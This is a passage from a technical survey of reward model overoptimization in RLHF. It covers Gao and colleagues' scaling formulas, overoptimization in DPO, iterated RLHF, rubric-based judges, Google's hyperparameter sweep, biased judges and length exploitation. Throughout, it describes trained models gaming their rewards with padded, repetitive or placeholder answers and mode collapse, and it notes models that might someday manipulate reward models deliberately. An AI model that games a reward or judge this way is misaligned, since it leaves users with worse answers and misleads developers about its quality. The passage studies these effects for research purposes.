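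The peak of the reinforcement learning curve comes from setting the derivative to zero:

a − b · ln d − b = 0, so d = exp(a/b − 1)

Substituting this back gives a peak gold score of b · exp(a/b − 1). With the invented values a = 1 and b = 0.4, the peak is at d = e^1.5, or about 4.48, which is a KL distance of about 20, and the gold score there is 1.79. At a KL distance of 100 the score has fallen to 0.79, and at about 148 it is back to zero, so the model is no better than before training. Under this formula, the whole gain disappears at e² (about 7.4) times the peak's KL distance, whatever the values of a and b.

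The curve is fairly flat near the peak but not symmetrical. Stopping at half the best KL distance lowers the score by about 5% from its peak, and going to twice that distance lowers it by about 8%. The loss is 15% at a quarter of the best distance and 39% at four times that distance. A developer who is unsure where the peak lies is therefore better off stopping too early than too late.

With larger proxies, the gold score peaked at a greater KL distance. For reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues could use the same value of a for all proxy sizes, while b fell smoothly as the proxy grew, roughly with the logarithm of its parameter count. Small changes in b have a large effect because b is in the denominator of an exponent. If a better proxy lowers b from 0.4 to 0.3 in the example, the peak moves from a KL distance of 20 to 106 and the best gold score rises from 1.79 to 3.09. This fits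 the Allen Institute's finding that its 70B reward model worked best with a smaller β than its 13B one. For best-of-N, both coefficients changed smoothly with proxy size.

More preference data also raised the gold score and reduced overoptimization, though a and b varied less regularly with the amount of data. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size predicted the gold model's choices little better than chance. Making four passes over the same comparisons gave no improvement, while making one pass over four times as many helped substantially.

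The size of the language model mattered less. A 6B model started from a higher gold score than the 1.2B model and gained less from optimization, but the two peaked at almost the same KL distance. Gao and colleagues tried only these two sizes. If the result holds generally, a developer could find the right distance on a small model and reuse it for a larger one trained against the same reward model.

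A KL distance found with one method cannot be reused for another. Reinforcement learning needed a far larger KL distance than best-of-N to reach the same gold score, and its gold score also began to fall at a far larger distance. The two methods looked much more alike when the gold score was plotted against the proxy score, though reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak.

### Noise and blind spots

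An imperfect proxy does not have to make things worse. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus independent random noise, and both are normally distributed. Among answers with a high proxy score, some owe it to quality and some to luck. The expected gold score then rises by a fixed share of each extra proxy point,

Var(gold) / [Var(gold) + Var(noise)]

With equal variances, half of every point gained on the proxy score is real. The developer gains less than the proxy score indicates but never loses by optimizing harder. The measured curves do turn down, so simple noise cannot fully explain them. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall to answers unlike any in the proxy's training data, where its scores stop tracking quality. They interpret the term with b as mainly the effect of such answers, and the amount by which a falls short of the proxy score's slope as a measure of the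 noise.

*Iterative Data Smoothing* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2024) gives an example of how a rare answer can get a very wrong score. Three answers have true values of 1, 0 and 0. The preference data compare the first with the second a thousand times, but the first with the third only once. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the third answer has a 27% chance of winning that single comparison. If it wins, the reward model fits the data best by scoring it infinitely far above the first, and strong optimization against that model then selects a worthless answer. The paper proposes gradually replacing the recorded labels during training with the reward model's own predicted probabilities, so that a pair seen once has little influence.

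In the experiments of Gao and colleagues, the gold model always preferred the answer it scored higher, so the labels were perfectly consistent. The proxies still went wrong, which means random labeling errors cannot explain the curves. Developers should therefore not expect more careful raters to eliminate overoptimization.

### The KL penalty as early stopping

Gao and colleagues also tested KL penalties of several strengths with a 1.2B language model and a 1.2B proxy. As theory predicts, the penalized runs had higher proxy scores at a given KL distance than the run without a penalty. But the gold score at a given distance did not depend on the penalty, so the penalty widened the gap between the two scores.

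The KL penalty made the runs settle at some KL distance instead of drifting further, so Gao and colleagues liken its effect on the gold score to early stopping. Lambert's textbook chapter says that a higher penalty reduces overoptimization at the same KL distance, which is hard to reconcile with this result.

In that setting β and the number of steps are largely one choice, because the gold score depends only on how far the model ends up from its reference. A developer who crossed five values of β with five run lengths would train 25 models to explore a single quantity, when checkpoints from one unpenalized run would cover much the same range of distances. The practical difference is that the stopping point matters little if the penalty is strong enough to make the run settle, whereas without a penalty the developer has to stop the run before the gold score falls. Perhaps InstructGPT's run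 at β = 0, which people rated poorly, went past its peak because it had neither a penalty nor an early stop, and a shorter run would have done well.

The equivalence probably needs a stable optimizer. In the SuperHF project's PPO sweep, the runs with little or no penalty seem to have failed because training was unstable, and it is not clear that stopping early would have prevented this. Gao and colleagues warn that their result may be particularly sensitive to training settings, most of which they left at default values. Their unpenalized runs were also still constrained, because PPO limits how far each update can move the model from its recent version, which slows its drift from the starting point. They do not know why this indirect limit seemed to cause less overoptimization than an explicit penalty.

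### What the simulation leaves out

All the numbers come from one environment, with GPT-3 models and InstructGPT's prompts. Gao and colleagues mention visually similar results on WebGPT, an OpenAI project on answering questions using a web browser, but call for tests in other environments.

Replacing people with a reward model also removes a source of error. A real labeller may prefer an answer that only looks right, and a reward model trained on such choices will learn to reward the appearance. In this experiment, the gold model's scores are correct by definition. The proxies also share the gold model's architecture, so they may share some of its mistakes, and shared mistakes don't show up as a gap between the scores. Both limitations suggest that real overoptimization could set in earlier than the curves indicate, but the experiment doesn't show how much earlier. Gao and colleagues also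 judged the language models of 2022 too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and they caution against extrapolating the curves to models that can.

The general pattern might carry over, with quality rising and then falling as distance from the reference increases. Researchers have since looked for this pattern using other training methods and other stand-ins for people.

### Overoptimization without a reward model

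Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* that DPO overoptimizes even though it has no separate reward model whose errors it could exploit. They found the same for two related methods, IPO and SLiC. IPO replaces DPO's logistic loss with a squared loss that targets a fixed margin between the preferred and rejected answers. SLiC uses a hinge loss, which stops widening the margin once it is large enough.

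The experiments used models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters from the open Pythia family, trained on 92,000 comparisons of Reddit summaries with seven values of β for each method and size. In place of a gold reward model, GPT-4 compared the models' summaries of 256 posts with the summaries in the dataset. For all three methods (DPO, IPO and SLiC), the win rate rose and then fell as a weaker constraint let the KL distance grow. The 1B models showed overoptimization almost at once, the 6.9B models much less, and the 6.9B model trained with IPO little or none. DPO and SLiC gave similar trends on a different model, the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2, and on Anthropic's dataset of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons.

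The number of training steps also affected the win rate, even within a single pass through the data. Most 6.9B runs with a weak constraint reached their best win rate in the first quarter of the pass, then got worse as the KL distance increased. Someone who scores only the finished runs in a sweep might therefore reject a small β that would have done well in a shorter run.

Rafailov and colleagues fitted the reinforcement learning formula to their win rates, and its error was half that of a quadratic in the KL distance. A quadratic in d, which is much like the best-of-N formula, fitted about as well as the reinforcement learning formula. Their data therefore support the hump but cannot show which formula is correct. A win rate near 50% on 256 prompts has a standard error of about three percentage points, so small differences between neighbouring values of β mean little.

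This can happen without a reward model because the DPO loss depends only on how the trained model's probabilities for two compared answers have changed relative to each other. Rafailov and colleagues give an example with three possible answers and two contradictory judgements, one preferring the first answer to the second and one the reverse. If the reference model gives those two answers equal probability, the loss is at its minimum whenever the trained model does too. The trained model could therefore give each of them 50%, or give each 1% and the remaining 98% to the third answer, which appears in no comparison. In a toy environment with a single comparison to learn from, DPO, IPO and SLiC all moved a substantial share of the probability onto sequences outside the data.

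Training statistics did not help find the peak. Among models of the same size, the win rate had no visible relation to the training loss or to how accurately the model's implicit reward ranked pairs of answers.

### Fresh comparisons between rounds

If the proxy fails on answers unlike its training data, an obvious remedy is to collect comparisons of the answers the model now gives, retrain the reward model and optimize again. Gao and colleagues worked out what their formula implies for this. Suppose k rounds each cover a distance of d/k, the distances add up, and a and b stay the same from round to round. Adding up the gains gives

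gold score = d · (a − b · ln d + b · ln k)

The added term grows with the number of rounds, k, and the peak gold score becomes k times as high. Four rounds would raise the peak in the earlier example from 1.79 to about 7.2. The authors expected this pattern to stop holding at some point, since k cannot grow forever.

In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four such rounds. Their language model was a Pythia with 410 million parameters, and their proxy reward models had 70 or 160 million. A 7B reward model trained on human preferences simulated the human's judgments. Each round added comparisons on 1,000 instructions and then ran 6,000 steps of PPO with a tiny KL coefficient of 0.0001. They repeated almost every configuration with eight random seeds, which few studies of this kind do.

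After the first round, the gold score collapsed once the KL distance passed about 200, and ended below that of the starting model. By the fourth round, the gold score stayed positive even at high distances, and the gap between the proxy and gold scores had narrowed. But the gains levelled off after about three rounds, and some overoptimization remained.

The best procedure trained each new reward model on all the comparisons collected so far and restarted the language model from the supervised model every time. Part of its advantage must come from having more data. But training on only the latest 1,000 instructions also prevented the collapse, so comparisons of the model's current answers seem to help even without more data. Averaging or otherwise combining the reward models from successive rounds gave no clear improvement over using the latest one, at least with the 70M proxies.

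When each round continued from the previous round's model, the model overoptimized again in the second round and did not recover. Its average gold score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth rounds. This doesn't quite refute the formula, which assumes that each round stops after a short distance, because Wolf and colleagues let their rounds run past the peak. But it does show that the assumption matters in practice. A developer who builds each round on the last has to stop every round in time, because a better reward model may not repair a model that has already gone too far.

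Restarting is more forgiving, but β may need retuning in each round, as after any other upgrade to the reward model.

### A judge with a checklist

Some recent training replaces the reward model with a language model judge that checks each answer against a rubric, a list of criteria written for the prompt. The reward is the weighted share of criteria that the judge marks as met. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, August 2026) trained Qwen3 models in this way on medical and scientific questions, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 training steps, GPT-4o-mini and a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded answers to benchmark questions that were not in the training data. Sonnet's grades served as the gold score. Sonnet cost about 20 times as much as GPT-4o-mini, which is why developers rarely train against such a judge.

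The gold score and the training judge's score both rose at first. On HealthBench-Hard, a set of 1,000 medical prompts with rubrics written by physicians, the 8B model's gold score peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score rose to 72%. The gap between the two scores grew from 29 to 44 percentage points. On ResearchQA, a benchmark of scholarly questions, the gold score fell about 22 points from its peak within 600 steps.

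Yang and colleagues argue that a judge with a constant bias could not produce this divergence, because it would only shift a curve up or down. They admit that a bias that changes with the model's answers could produce it, and that the two scores alone cannot rule this out. The answers support their interpretation, however. Late in training, they were mostly repeated headers and placeholder lists, and every answer to the science questions reached the length limit.

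The remedy, Rubric Dropout, removes a random share of the criteria at every training step and computes the reward from the rest. It borrows from dropout, a standard technique that disables random parts of a neural network during training so that the network cannot rely on any one of them. All answers to the same prompt are scored on the same reduced rubric, so their rewards remain comparable. A trick that satisfies one generic criterion, such as "well-organized", earns its reward only on some steps.

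The table below shows the results for the 8B model. All figures are percentages, and all except the peaks are averages over steps 400 to 600. The third column adds the reported gold score and the reported gap between the judges.

| Run | Training reward | Training judge on benchmark | Gold score | Peak gold score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical, no dropout | 98.0 | 68.5 | 28.2 | 31.2 |
| Medical, 30% dropout | 97.8 | 67.9 | 29.2 | 30.9 |
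| Medical, 50% dropout | 97.6 | 68.5 | 30.1 | 31.5 |
| Science, no dropout | 94.8 | 87.6 | 50.4 | 67.5 |
| Science, 30% dropout | 96.3 | 86.7 | 56.8 | 69.4 |
| Science, 50% dropout | 95.7 | 86.9 | 57.4 | 69.8 |

On the medical questions, training reward ranked the three runs in the reverse order of their gold scores. The training judge's benchmark scores were hardly more informative, so using prompts and criteria that are new to the model does not help much when the same judge does the scoring. On science, these scores were slightly higher for the run with the lowest gold score.

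Dropout mostly slowed the decline rather than preventing it. On science, the run without dropout fell 21.5 points from its peak, and the run with 50% dropout fell 16.4. The peaks differed little, so a developer who could use the gold judge to stop at the right step would have got most of the benefit without dropout. When Yang and colleagues extended the 8B runs to two passes through the data, the model trained with dropout kept its lead.

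The dropout rate needs tuning. In a medical sweep from 20% to 60%, the late gold score was best at 50%, but at 60% it fell below that of the run without dropout, possibly because the remaining criteria no longer covered everything that matters. Near-duplicate criteria weaken the method. If a rubric states the same requirement in three ways and drops each independently half the time, all three disappear together on only one step in eight. The Block Dropout variant therefore groups similar criteria and drops them as a unit. In the reported comparisons, it raised the late gold score further, by 0.8 points on medicine and 1.5 on science for the 8B model.

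Gains of that size need repeated runs to be convincing, and almost every configuration had only one. The exception is the 4B model on medical questions, which Yang and colleagues trained twice with each kind of dropout at 50%. The two runs with ordinary dropout averaged gold scores of 26.2% and 23.1%, against 23.2% without dropout, so only one showed a benefit. The two-point medical gain for the 8B model is smaller than the 3.1-point difference between those two runs. The seven-point gain on science is more than twice that difference, but it too comes from a single pair of runs.

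## Google's sweep of 3,500 training runs

For *RLHF Algorithms Ranked*, Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues (2025) trained more than 3,500 models, using over 30,000 hours on Google's TPU chips. The team, nearly all at Google Research, calls this the most computationally intensive comparison of RLHF algorithms to date. They set out to extend *Back to Basics* (Ahmadian, 2024), which argued that PPO is needlessly complicated for RLHF and that versions of REINFORCE, an older and simpler algorithm, do better. They also published the best settings they found, so that readers don't have to search for them.

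### Two rounds of selection

Every run started from a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model that Google had already fine-tuned for one of two tasks. One task was summarizing Reddit posts from the TL;DR dataset, and the other used Anthropic's comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness. A 2B reward model trained on human preferences supplied the reward for both. For summaries, the team also tried a fixed rule that combined a length penalty with ROUGE, which measures how much wording a summary shares with one written by a person.

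Each algorithm had a grid of three settings with three values each, for 27 combinations. The learning rate was 10⁻⁷, 10⁻⁶ or 10⁻⁵, and the KL coefficient, which the paper calls α, was 0.05, 0.1 or 0.3. The third setting depended on the algorithm.

The team filtered the runs by a combination of reward and ROUGE. For the runs trained on the reward model, a Gemma 7B judge then compared the best run of each algorithm with the starting model on 200 prompts. These are some of the win rates, in percent.

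| Algorithm | Summarization | Helpfulness and harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 75 | 68 |
| DPO | 69 | 69 |
| REINFORCE with baseline | 69 | 69 |
| IPO | 69 | 51 |
| Best-of-N cloning | 68 | 58 |
| PPO | 58 | 59 |
| Deep Q-network | 35 | 42 |

(Best-of-N cloning trains the model to imitate the best of N answers. The DPO here is an online version that collects new comparisons during training, so it does have rollouts.)

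Four of the 18 algorithms in the full table scored below 50% on summarization, and five did on helpfulness and harmlessness. In those cases, even after a full sweep, the judge preferred the untuned model to the run that the filter had picked. Spangher and colleagues list IPO among the "consistently top-performing" algorithms, but its win rate against the untuned model on helpfulness and harmlessness was close to 50%.

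The filter includes the training reward, so it shares some of that reward's bias towards strong optimization. ROUGE should help, because a nonsensical summary shares few words with a human one. But in the runs trained on the fixed rule, ROUGE was already part of the reward, so it added little information. The judge also scored only the runs that passed the filter, so it could not identify a good model that had been rejected for its modest reward.

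### The winning settings

The published table lists 48 best settings for 16 of the algorithms, one for each algorithm on each combination of task and reward. Counted by value, these settings show a less clear pattern than the team's summary describes.

| Setting | Number of winners at each value |
|---|---|
| Learning rate | 33 at 10⁻⁷, 9 at 5 × 10⁻⁷, 6 at 10⁻⁶, none at 10⁻⁵ |
| KL coefficient | 17 at 0.05, 16 at 0.1, 15 at 0.3 |
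| Temperature (four algorithms only) | 8 at 1.0, none at 1.5, 4 at 2.0 |

Spangher and colleagues write that the best models tend to use the smallest learning rates and temperatures, with KL coefficients towards the low end. The counts clearly support the claim about the learning rate but barely support the one about the KL coefficient, since its three values won almost equally often. If training had been perfect and reward had been the only selection criterion, a coefficient of 0.05 would have won every time.

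This may be because the low learning rate had already kept the models near the reference. The KL penalty would then be small whatever its coefficient, and chance would largely determine which coefficient wins. The team suggests something similar when it describes small updates and a strong KL penalty as alternative ways to restrain a model, and warns that using both may restrain it too much. The KL distances of the winning models would show whether this explanation is right.

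The temperature result is ambiguous because the paper defines T_out as "decoder output temperature", which could refer to sampling during training or during evaluation. It is presumably the rollout temperature, since the team swept it alongside the training settings. But if the finished models also generated their test answers at that temperature, part of the advantage of 1.0 may come from decoding rather than from what the models learned.

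The best temperature also varies by algorithm. Both versions of REINFORCE always did best at 1.0, while PPO and path consistency learning, the other two algorithms with a temperature setting, did best at 2.0 in four of six cases. So the advantage of low temperatures comes mostly from the REINFORCE results.

### Winners at the edge of the grid

Google's *A scientific approach to improving model performance*, a guide to tuning machine-learning models, calls a search space suspicious if its best point lies close to the boundary, and recommends widening the range and searching again. Two-thirds of the winners in the RLHF sweep used the lowest learning rate on the grid. That is good evidence that 10⁻⁵ was too high for these models and this budget, but the best rate could be 10⁻⁷ or well below it. Nine winners used 5 × 10⁻⁷, which is not on the stated grid, so the team evidently tried extra rates.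 No winner used a rate below 10⁻⁷, and the paper mentions no runs there.

A small learning rate can also perform best because it limits training. According to the guide, anything that makes training worse can act as a regularizer, and a small rate can do this by "hobbling the optimization process". If the reward model is poor, staying near the reference may give the best available result, but a higher rate with fewer steps might have produced the same model sooner. This grid did not vary the number of steps, so its results do not separate the effect of a good learning rate from that of a form of early stopping.

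Whether a learning rate is low depends on the grid. *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models* (2026) also reports that the smallest learning rate did slightly better than the others in a DPO sweep on paraphrase detection, but that rate was 5 × 10⁻⁶, fifty times the lowest in Google's grid. In *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, Mahadik and Golebiowski (2026) trained DPO models of several sizes on a dense grid. The best learning rate changed with model size, and good settings for one training dataset did not carry over to another. They conclude that developers need to tune DPO for each combination of model, dataset and evaluation objective.

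This makes Google's table less useful as a set of recipes. Even within the study, only three of the 16 algorithms (actor-critic, REINFORCE with baseline and policy iteration) had the same best settings on all three combinations of task and reward.

The temperature grid started at 1.0, so it could not show whether a lower value would have been even better. Experiments on mathematics and programming, where a program checks the answers, have tested lower values. *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025) compared 0.6, 0.85 and 1.0 in training on mathematics and found that 0.85 worked best. The model explored too little at 0.6, while at 1.0 it explored too much at first and its early rewards were low. For code, *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) found that lower temperatures made training steadier but gave worse results, while high ones risked instability.

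The usable temperature range also depends on the model. *Breaking Training Bottlenecks* (2026) reports that training failed at 0.6, a standard choice, while Qwen-3 trained stably at 1.8. *Exploring Multi-Temperature Strategies for Token- and Rollout-Level Control in RLVR* (2025) finds that the ranking of temperatures can flip as training proceeds, so short trials may not identify the best one. These results all come from tasks with checkable answers. They may not hold for a reward model that overrates strange text, because higher temperatures produce more of it.

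### Details that do not add up

The number of algorithms is 17 in the abstract, 16 in the introduction and 18 in the table of win rates. The 16 may be left over from an earlier workshop paper, *Back-to-Basics Revisited*, which covered that many. The 3,500 runs are harder to explain, because the stated grid of 17 algorithms, 27 combinations and three pairings of task and reward needs only 1,377. Extra learning rates and repeated seeds could account for the rest. Repeated seeds would make the winners more trustworthy, while extra settings would make them less so.

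DPO's best setting for summaries was a β of 0 under both rewards. The paper describes its β as a "regularization weight", presumably on some additional term. In the standard DPO loss, a β of 0 makes the loss the same for every model, so if a reader copied the value into ordinary DPO software, training would not change the model.

### High rewards from repeated answers

Spangher and colleagues warn that some runs earned artificially high rewards through mode collapse, which they describe as repeated identical outputs. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) defines the term a little more broadly, as a model concentrating on a few high-reward answers and suppressing others that are equally valid. The formula for π_β predicts this concentration as β approaches 0, even with an accurate reward model.

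Collapse is hard to detect by scoring answers one at a time. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) points out that each answer from a collapsed model may be good on the measured dimensions, and the fault appears only when someone compares the answers with one another. A judge can partly detect collapse, but only if the developer shows it several answers and asks about diversity. Google's judge compared one tuned answer with one untuned answer per prompt, yet the team says the problem became evident when it compared win rates with reward curves. Comparing the two would work if the repeated answer was plainly wrong for the prompt, as most stock summaries would be. It would work less well for a general assistant that had settled into one acceptable style.

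The paper's examples of bad behaviour are cruder. One summary is the single letter "A", and another repeats the fragment "increa" until it runs out of space. Repetition within an answer is easy to spot, and is a different fault from giving the same answer to different prompts. The paper doesn't give the rewards for these answers, so we can't tell how badly the reward model misjudged them.

A larger KL coefficient can preserve variety, but its effect on how many problems the model solves depends on the task. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) tested coefficients from 0.001 to 0.3 on a small Qwen model and compared them with a method that replays correct solutions found earlier in training. On the PantryPlan task, a coefficient of 0.3 gave a diversity score of 0.93, against 0.56 for replay, and the model solved slightly more problems within eight attempts. On MathIR,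 the same coefficient again gave more diversity, but the model solved only 21% of problems, against 82% with replay. The penalty therefore works well when the reference model already gives varied and correct answers.

### How much of a winner's lead is luck

A tuned model that is exactly as good as its opponent should win half the time. Over 200 prompts, the standard error of its win rate is √(0.5 × 0.5/200), or 3.5 percentage points. If a sweep produces 27 such models, with independent errors, and the developer keeps the one with the highest win rate, the chosen model will show a win rate of about 57% on average, seven points above its true rate. This is because the largest of 27 draws from a normal distribution lies on average about two standard errors above the mean. The chance that at least one of the 27 would look significantly better than its opponent on an ordinary test at the 5% level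 is also about even.

These numbers are illustrative, because Google filtered settings by reward and ROUGE and measured win rate later with another scorer. The calculation also assumes that the models are equally good. If their true win rates varied with a standard deviation of 3.5 points, the winner would appear about ten points above average, and half of that lead would be real. Testing every model on the same prompts partly correlates their errors, which reduces the bias. A correlation of 0.5 would reduce it from seven points to five. A developer can remove the bias from the reported figure by retesting the winner on new prompts, though this won't recover a better model that lost by bad luck.

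The ranking of algorithms rests on the win rates. On summarization, the five best scores run from 68% to 75%. If five algorithms all had a true win rate of 70% and their errors were independent, their scores would typically spread over about 7.5 points by chance. GRPO's lead is thus no larger than one would expect if all five were equally good. The deep Q-network, at 35%, is much too far below this group for chance to explain the difference.

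### A judge that errs three times in ten

The team estimated its judge's accuracy at 70%. The effect on a win rate follows from a formula that Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, gives for judges with two possible verdicts. Let θ be the true win rate, q₁ the probability that the judge recognizes a real win, and q₀ the probability that it recognizes a real loss. The expected measured win rate is

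p = θ · q₁ + (1 − θ) · (1 − q₀)

If both probabilities are 0.7, this becomes p = 0.3 + 0.4θ. A model that people prefer 60% of the time then shows a win rate of 54%. Using more prompts reduces the standard error but not this bias. The team chose 200 prompts to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. At the 5% significance level, that requires a measured win rate of about 60%, which a model would reach with this judge only if people preferred it 75% of the time.

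Symmetric errors do not fit Google's results, however, because they cap the expected win rate at 70%, even for a model that wins every time, and GRPO scored 75%. The three algorithms at 69% would need a true win rate of 97.5%. The judge may have been more accurate on these pairs than on the ones used to test it, or its errors may have favoured tuned models. If it correctly labelled 90% of their wins but only 50% of their losses, its accuracy on an even mix would still be 70%, but a model no better than its opponent would also show a win rate of 70%.

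The paper contains slight evidence of such a bias. It also reports win rates from a 2B reward model, and the 7B judge's win rates are higher in 35 of the 36 cases and equal in the other. If the 7B judge were simply more accurate, it would have given good models higher scores and bad models lower ones, but it gave the deep Q-network a higher score too.

If the error rates are known, the formula can be solved for the true win rate. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends this correction, with error rates estimated from a set of answers that people have labelled:

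θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

For Google's judge with symmetric errors, the denominator is 0.4, so the correction multiplies the standard error by 2.5, from 3.5 points to nearly nine. Uncertainty about the error rates increases it further. On real comparisons with human labels, *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) found that this estimator's confidence intervals were 76 to 96 points wide on average, making them almost useless to a developer. Other estimators that use the same labels did better.

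In a sweep, a developer would like to measure the judge's errors once and reuse them for every run, but different settings can produce different kinds of answers. Fiedler shows that the errors can vary a great deal with the model being judged. When Mistral Large graded answers to biology questions, the correction's denominator was 0.38 for one model's answers and 0.09 for another's, where 0 means the verdicts carry no information. In one comparison, correcting with shared error rates led to a confident choice of the wrong model.

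### One learning rate and no sweep

In *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024), Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues fixed their hyperparameters instead of sweeping them as Google did. They reproduced an earlier OpenAI project on the same Reddit summaries. OpenAI had swept the learning rate separately for the supervised model, the reward model and PPO, but Huang and colleagues used 3 × 10⁻⁶ for all three, with Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. They set β to 0.05 and the sampling temperature to 0.7, and used their repeated runs to test four random seeds.

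GPT-3.5 preferred the best 6.9B model's summaries to human-written ones nearly 80% of the time, and the two larger sizes both outperformed the 1.3B model that OpenAI had released. The learning rate was thirty times the one that won most often in Google's sweep. This shows that PPO can work on this task without such a low rate, but not that Google's choice was wrong, since the models and training set-ups differ.

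Reporting every seed avoids the bias of selecting only the best run, but it does not establish that 3 × 10⁻⁶ is the best learning rate or that it suits every model size. Two of the 1B runs reached KL distances of about 50 and 85. Their models had learned to omit the spaces between words, and GPT-3.5 preferred their summaries less than 20% of the time. Yet their reward was higher than that of the other 1B runs, even after subtracting the KL penalty. The 1B reward model was probably part of the cause, since it agreed with GPT-3.5 on only about 40% of comparisons, compared with 73% and 77% for the larger reward models.

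Google's tuning guide recommends considering several reruns of the best configuration to see how much results vary between seeds. Huang and colleagues had such reruns, but a developer who chose the 1B model with the highest reward would still have picked one of the two that had stopped using spaces.

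## Sweeps that reward longer answers

A long answer is harder to judge than a summary with no spaces between its words, which is clearly a failure whatever its reward. The long answer may contain more of what the user needed or only more words, and a reward model trained on people's choices can learn to reward both.

Under ideal training, the average length L of the answers to a prompt, in tokens, responds to t = 1/β just as expected human value does, through its covariance with the proxy score:

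dE[L]/dt = Cov(L, r)

If longer answers to a prompt tend to score higher, a smaller β produces longer answers. A sweep that keeps the run with the highest reward will tend to keep a wordy model, even though nobody decided that answers should be long.

### How much of the reward was length

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured how much of PPO's reward gain came from length. They trained models based on LLaMA-7B on three datasets. WebGPT contains human comparisons of answers to general questions. Stack contains technical questions from Stack Exchange, with answers ranked by upvotes. RLCD contains conversations in which a language model wrote both replies, one of them after being instructed, for example, to be unhelpful. They chose their settings, including a KL coefficient of 0.04, by reward and by a simulated preference test, so their standard runs already reflected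 some tuning on automated scores.

To separate the effect of length from other effects, the group sorted answers into bins 20 tokens wide and compared rewards before and after PPO within each bin. The weighted average of these differences is the reward gain at equal length.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length before PPO, in tokens | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average length after PPO | 230 | 257 | 94 |
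| Share of the reward gain that remains at equal length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Correlation of reward with length among answers to one prompt | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| How often the labels favour the longer answer | 56% | 60% | 63% |

On WebGPT, almost the entire gain came from longer answers, with only 2% remaining at equal length. The 2% figure is uncertain because few answers after PPO were as short as those before it, which leaves little to compare within each length bin. A run with a stronger KL penalty, whose answer lengths overlapped more with the originals, kept 15% of its gain at equal length. The share was higher on Stack, perhaps partly because answers there were already close to the length limit and had little room to grow. The method also attributes to length the effect of anything that tends to come with it, such as a second example, so it can't show that the extra words added nothing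 useful.

The labels favoured longer answers only moderately, yet the reward models' scores followed length closely. Singhal and colleagues trace this to the minority of pairs on which the models had high confidence. On those pairs, the models usually scored the longer answer higher, even when it was the wrong one.

### A reward that only counts tokens

The group then replaced the reward model with a score that depends on length alone:

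r(y) = 1 − |L/L* − 1|

Here L* is a target length, set at 156 tokens for WebGPT, 250 for Stack and 120 for RLCD. An answer of exactly that length scores 1, and the score falls as answers get shorter or longer. A panel of OpenAI models that imitates human raters compared the fine-tuned models' answers with the reference model's on 500 prompts. The table gives win rates in percent, with average answer lengths in brackets.

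| Method | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with the learned reward | 58 (230) | 58 (257) | 63 (94) |
| PPO with the length reward | 56 (118) | 59 (252) | 64 (98) |
| PPO with the length reward, no KL penalty | 53 (167) | 58 (248) | 51 (163) |
| Longest of eight reference answers | 48 (141) | 57 (249) | 52 (117) |

The length reward's win rate came within two points of the learned reward's on every dataset. A developer relying on these win rates could not have told which model had learned anything from preference data.

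A simple preference for length among the judges doesn't fit the WebGPT results. The length-only run wrote just 18 tokens more than the reference model and won 56% of the time, while choosing the longest of eight answers from the reference model gave an average of 141 tokens and a 48% win rate. Removing the KL penalty gave longer answers and a lower win rate on both WebGPT and RLCD. Singhal and colleagues therefore caution that the KL term may let length-only training learn useful features. Repetitive padding would take the model far from its reference, so the penalty may push it towards more descriptive answers instead.

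The formula for π_β makes this explanation a little puzzling. When the reward depends only on length, two answers of equal length gain or lose probability by the same factor. Ideal training would therefore change only how often the model produces answers of each length, and any other improvement must come from PPO's departures from the ideal. Perhaps training also made the model less erratic at the group's decoding temperature of 0.9. The win rate rose 6 to 14 points above an even split even though the reward contained no direct information about quality.

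Tripling the KL coefficient to 0.12 cut the average output length from 230 to 120 tokens on WebGPT and from 257 to 250 on Stack, but raised it from 94 to 97 on RLCD. Reward fell on all three datasets, and the judges preferred the standard run 55% to 57% of the time. Larger coefficients kept PPO from converging.

Reward scaling gave a more useful result on WebGPT. It subtracts a running average from the scores and divides the result by a running standard deviation, which also changes the effective β. Answers shrank from the standard run's 230 tokens to 128, and the judges rated the two runs about equal, with a 49% win rate for reward scaling. But its reward was 0.30 points lower. None of the changes to PPO in these experiments matched the standard run's reward, so selecting on reward alone would have kept the model with the longer answers.

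### Comparing scores at equal length

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *ODIN*, designed a large hyperparameter study around this problem. They trained Vicuna-7B, an open chatbot based on Meta's Llama 2, on prompts from OpenAssistant, a collection of conversations that volunteers wrote and ranked. GPT-4 then rated each trained model's answer alongside Vicuna's own on 300 prompts. It saw every pair in both orders, and an answer won only if it came out ahead in one order and at least level in the other. The study's measure is

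win score = 50 + 100 × (wins − losses)/n

where n is the number of prompts. With 150 wins, 90 losses and 60 ties, the win score is 70. A win rate that counts ties as half would be 60%, so the win score doubles the distance from 50, and a difference of two points is smaller than it sounds. Its standard error in this example is about five points.

Chen and colleagues plotted this score against the average length of the answers instead of using it to rank runs. A run lies on the Pareto front if no other run scores higher with answers of the same length or shorter. One method beats another if its front is higher at the same length.

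The two ways of choosing can disagree. Suppose a team runs a sweep of loose and tight PPO clipping, each with three values of β, starting from a model whose answers average 220 tokens.

| Clipping | β | Average length | Win score | Win score less 1 point per 10 extra tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose | 0.02 | 230 | 54 | 53 |
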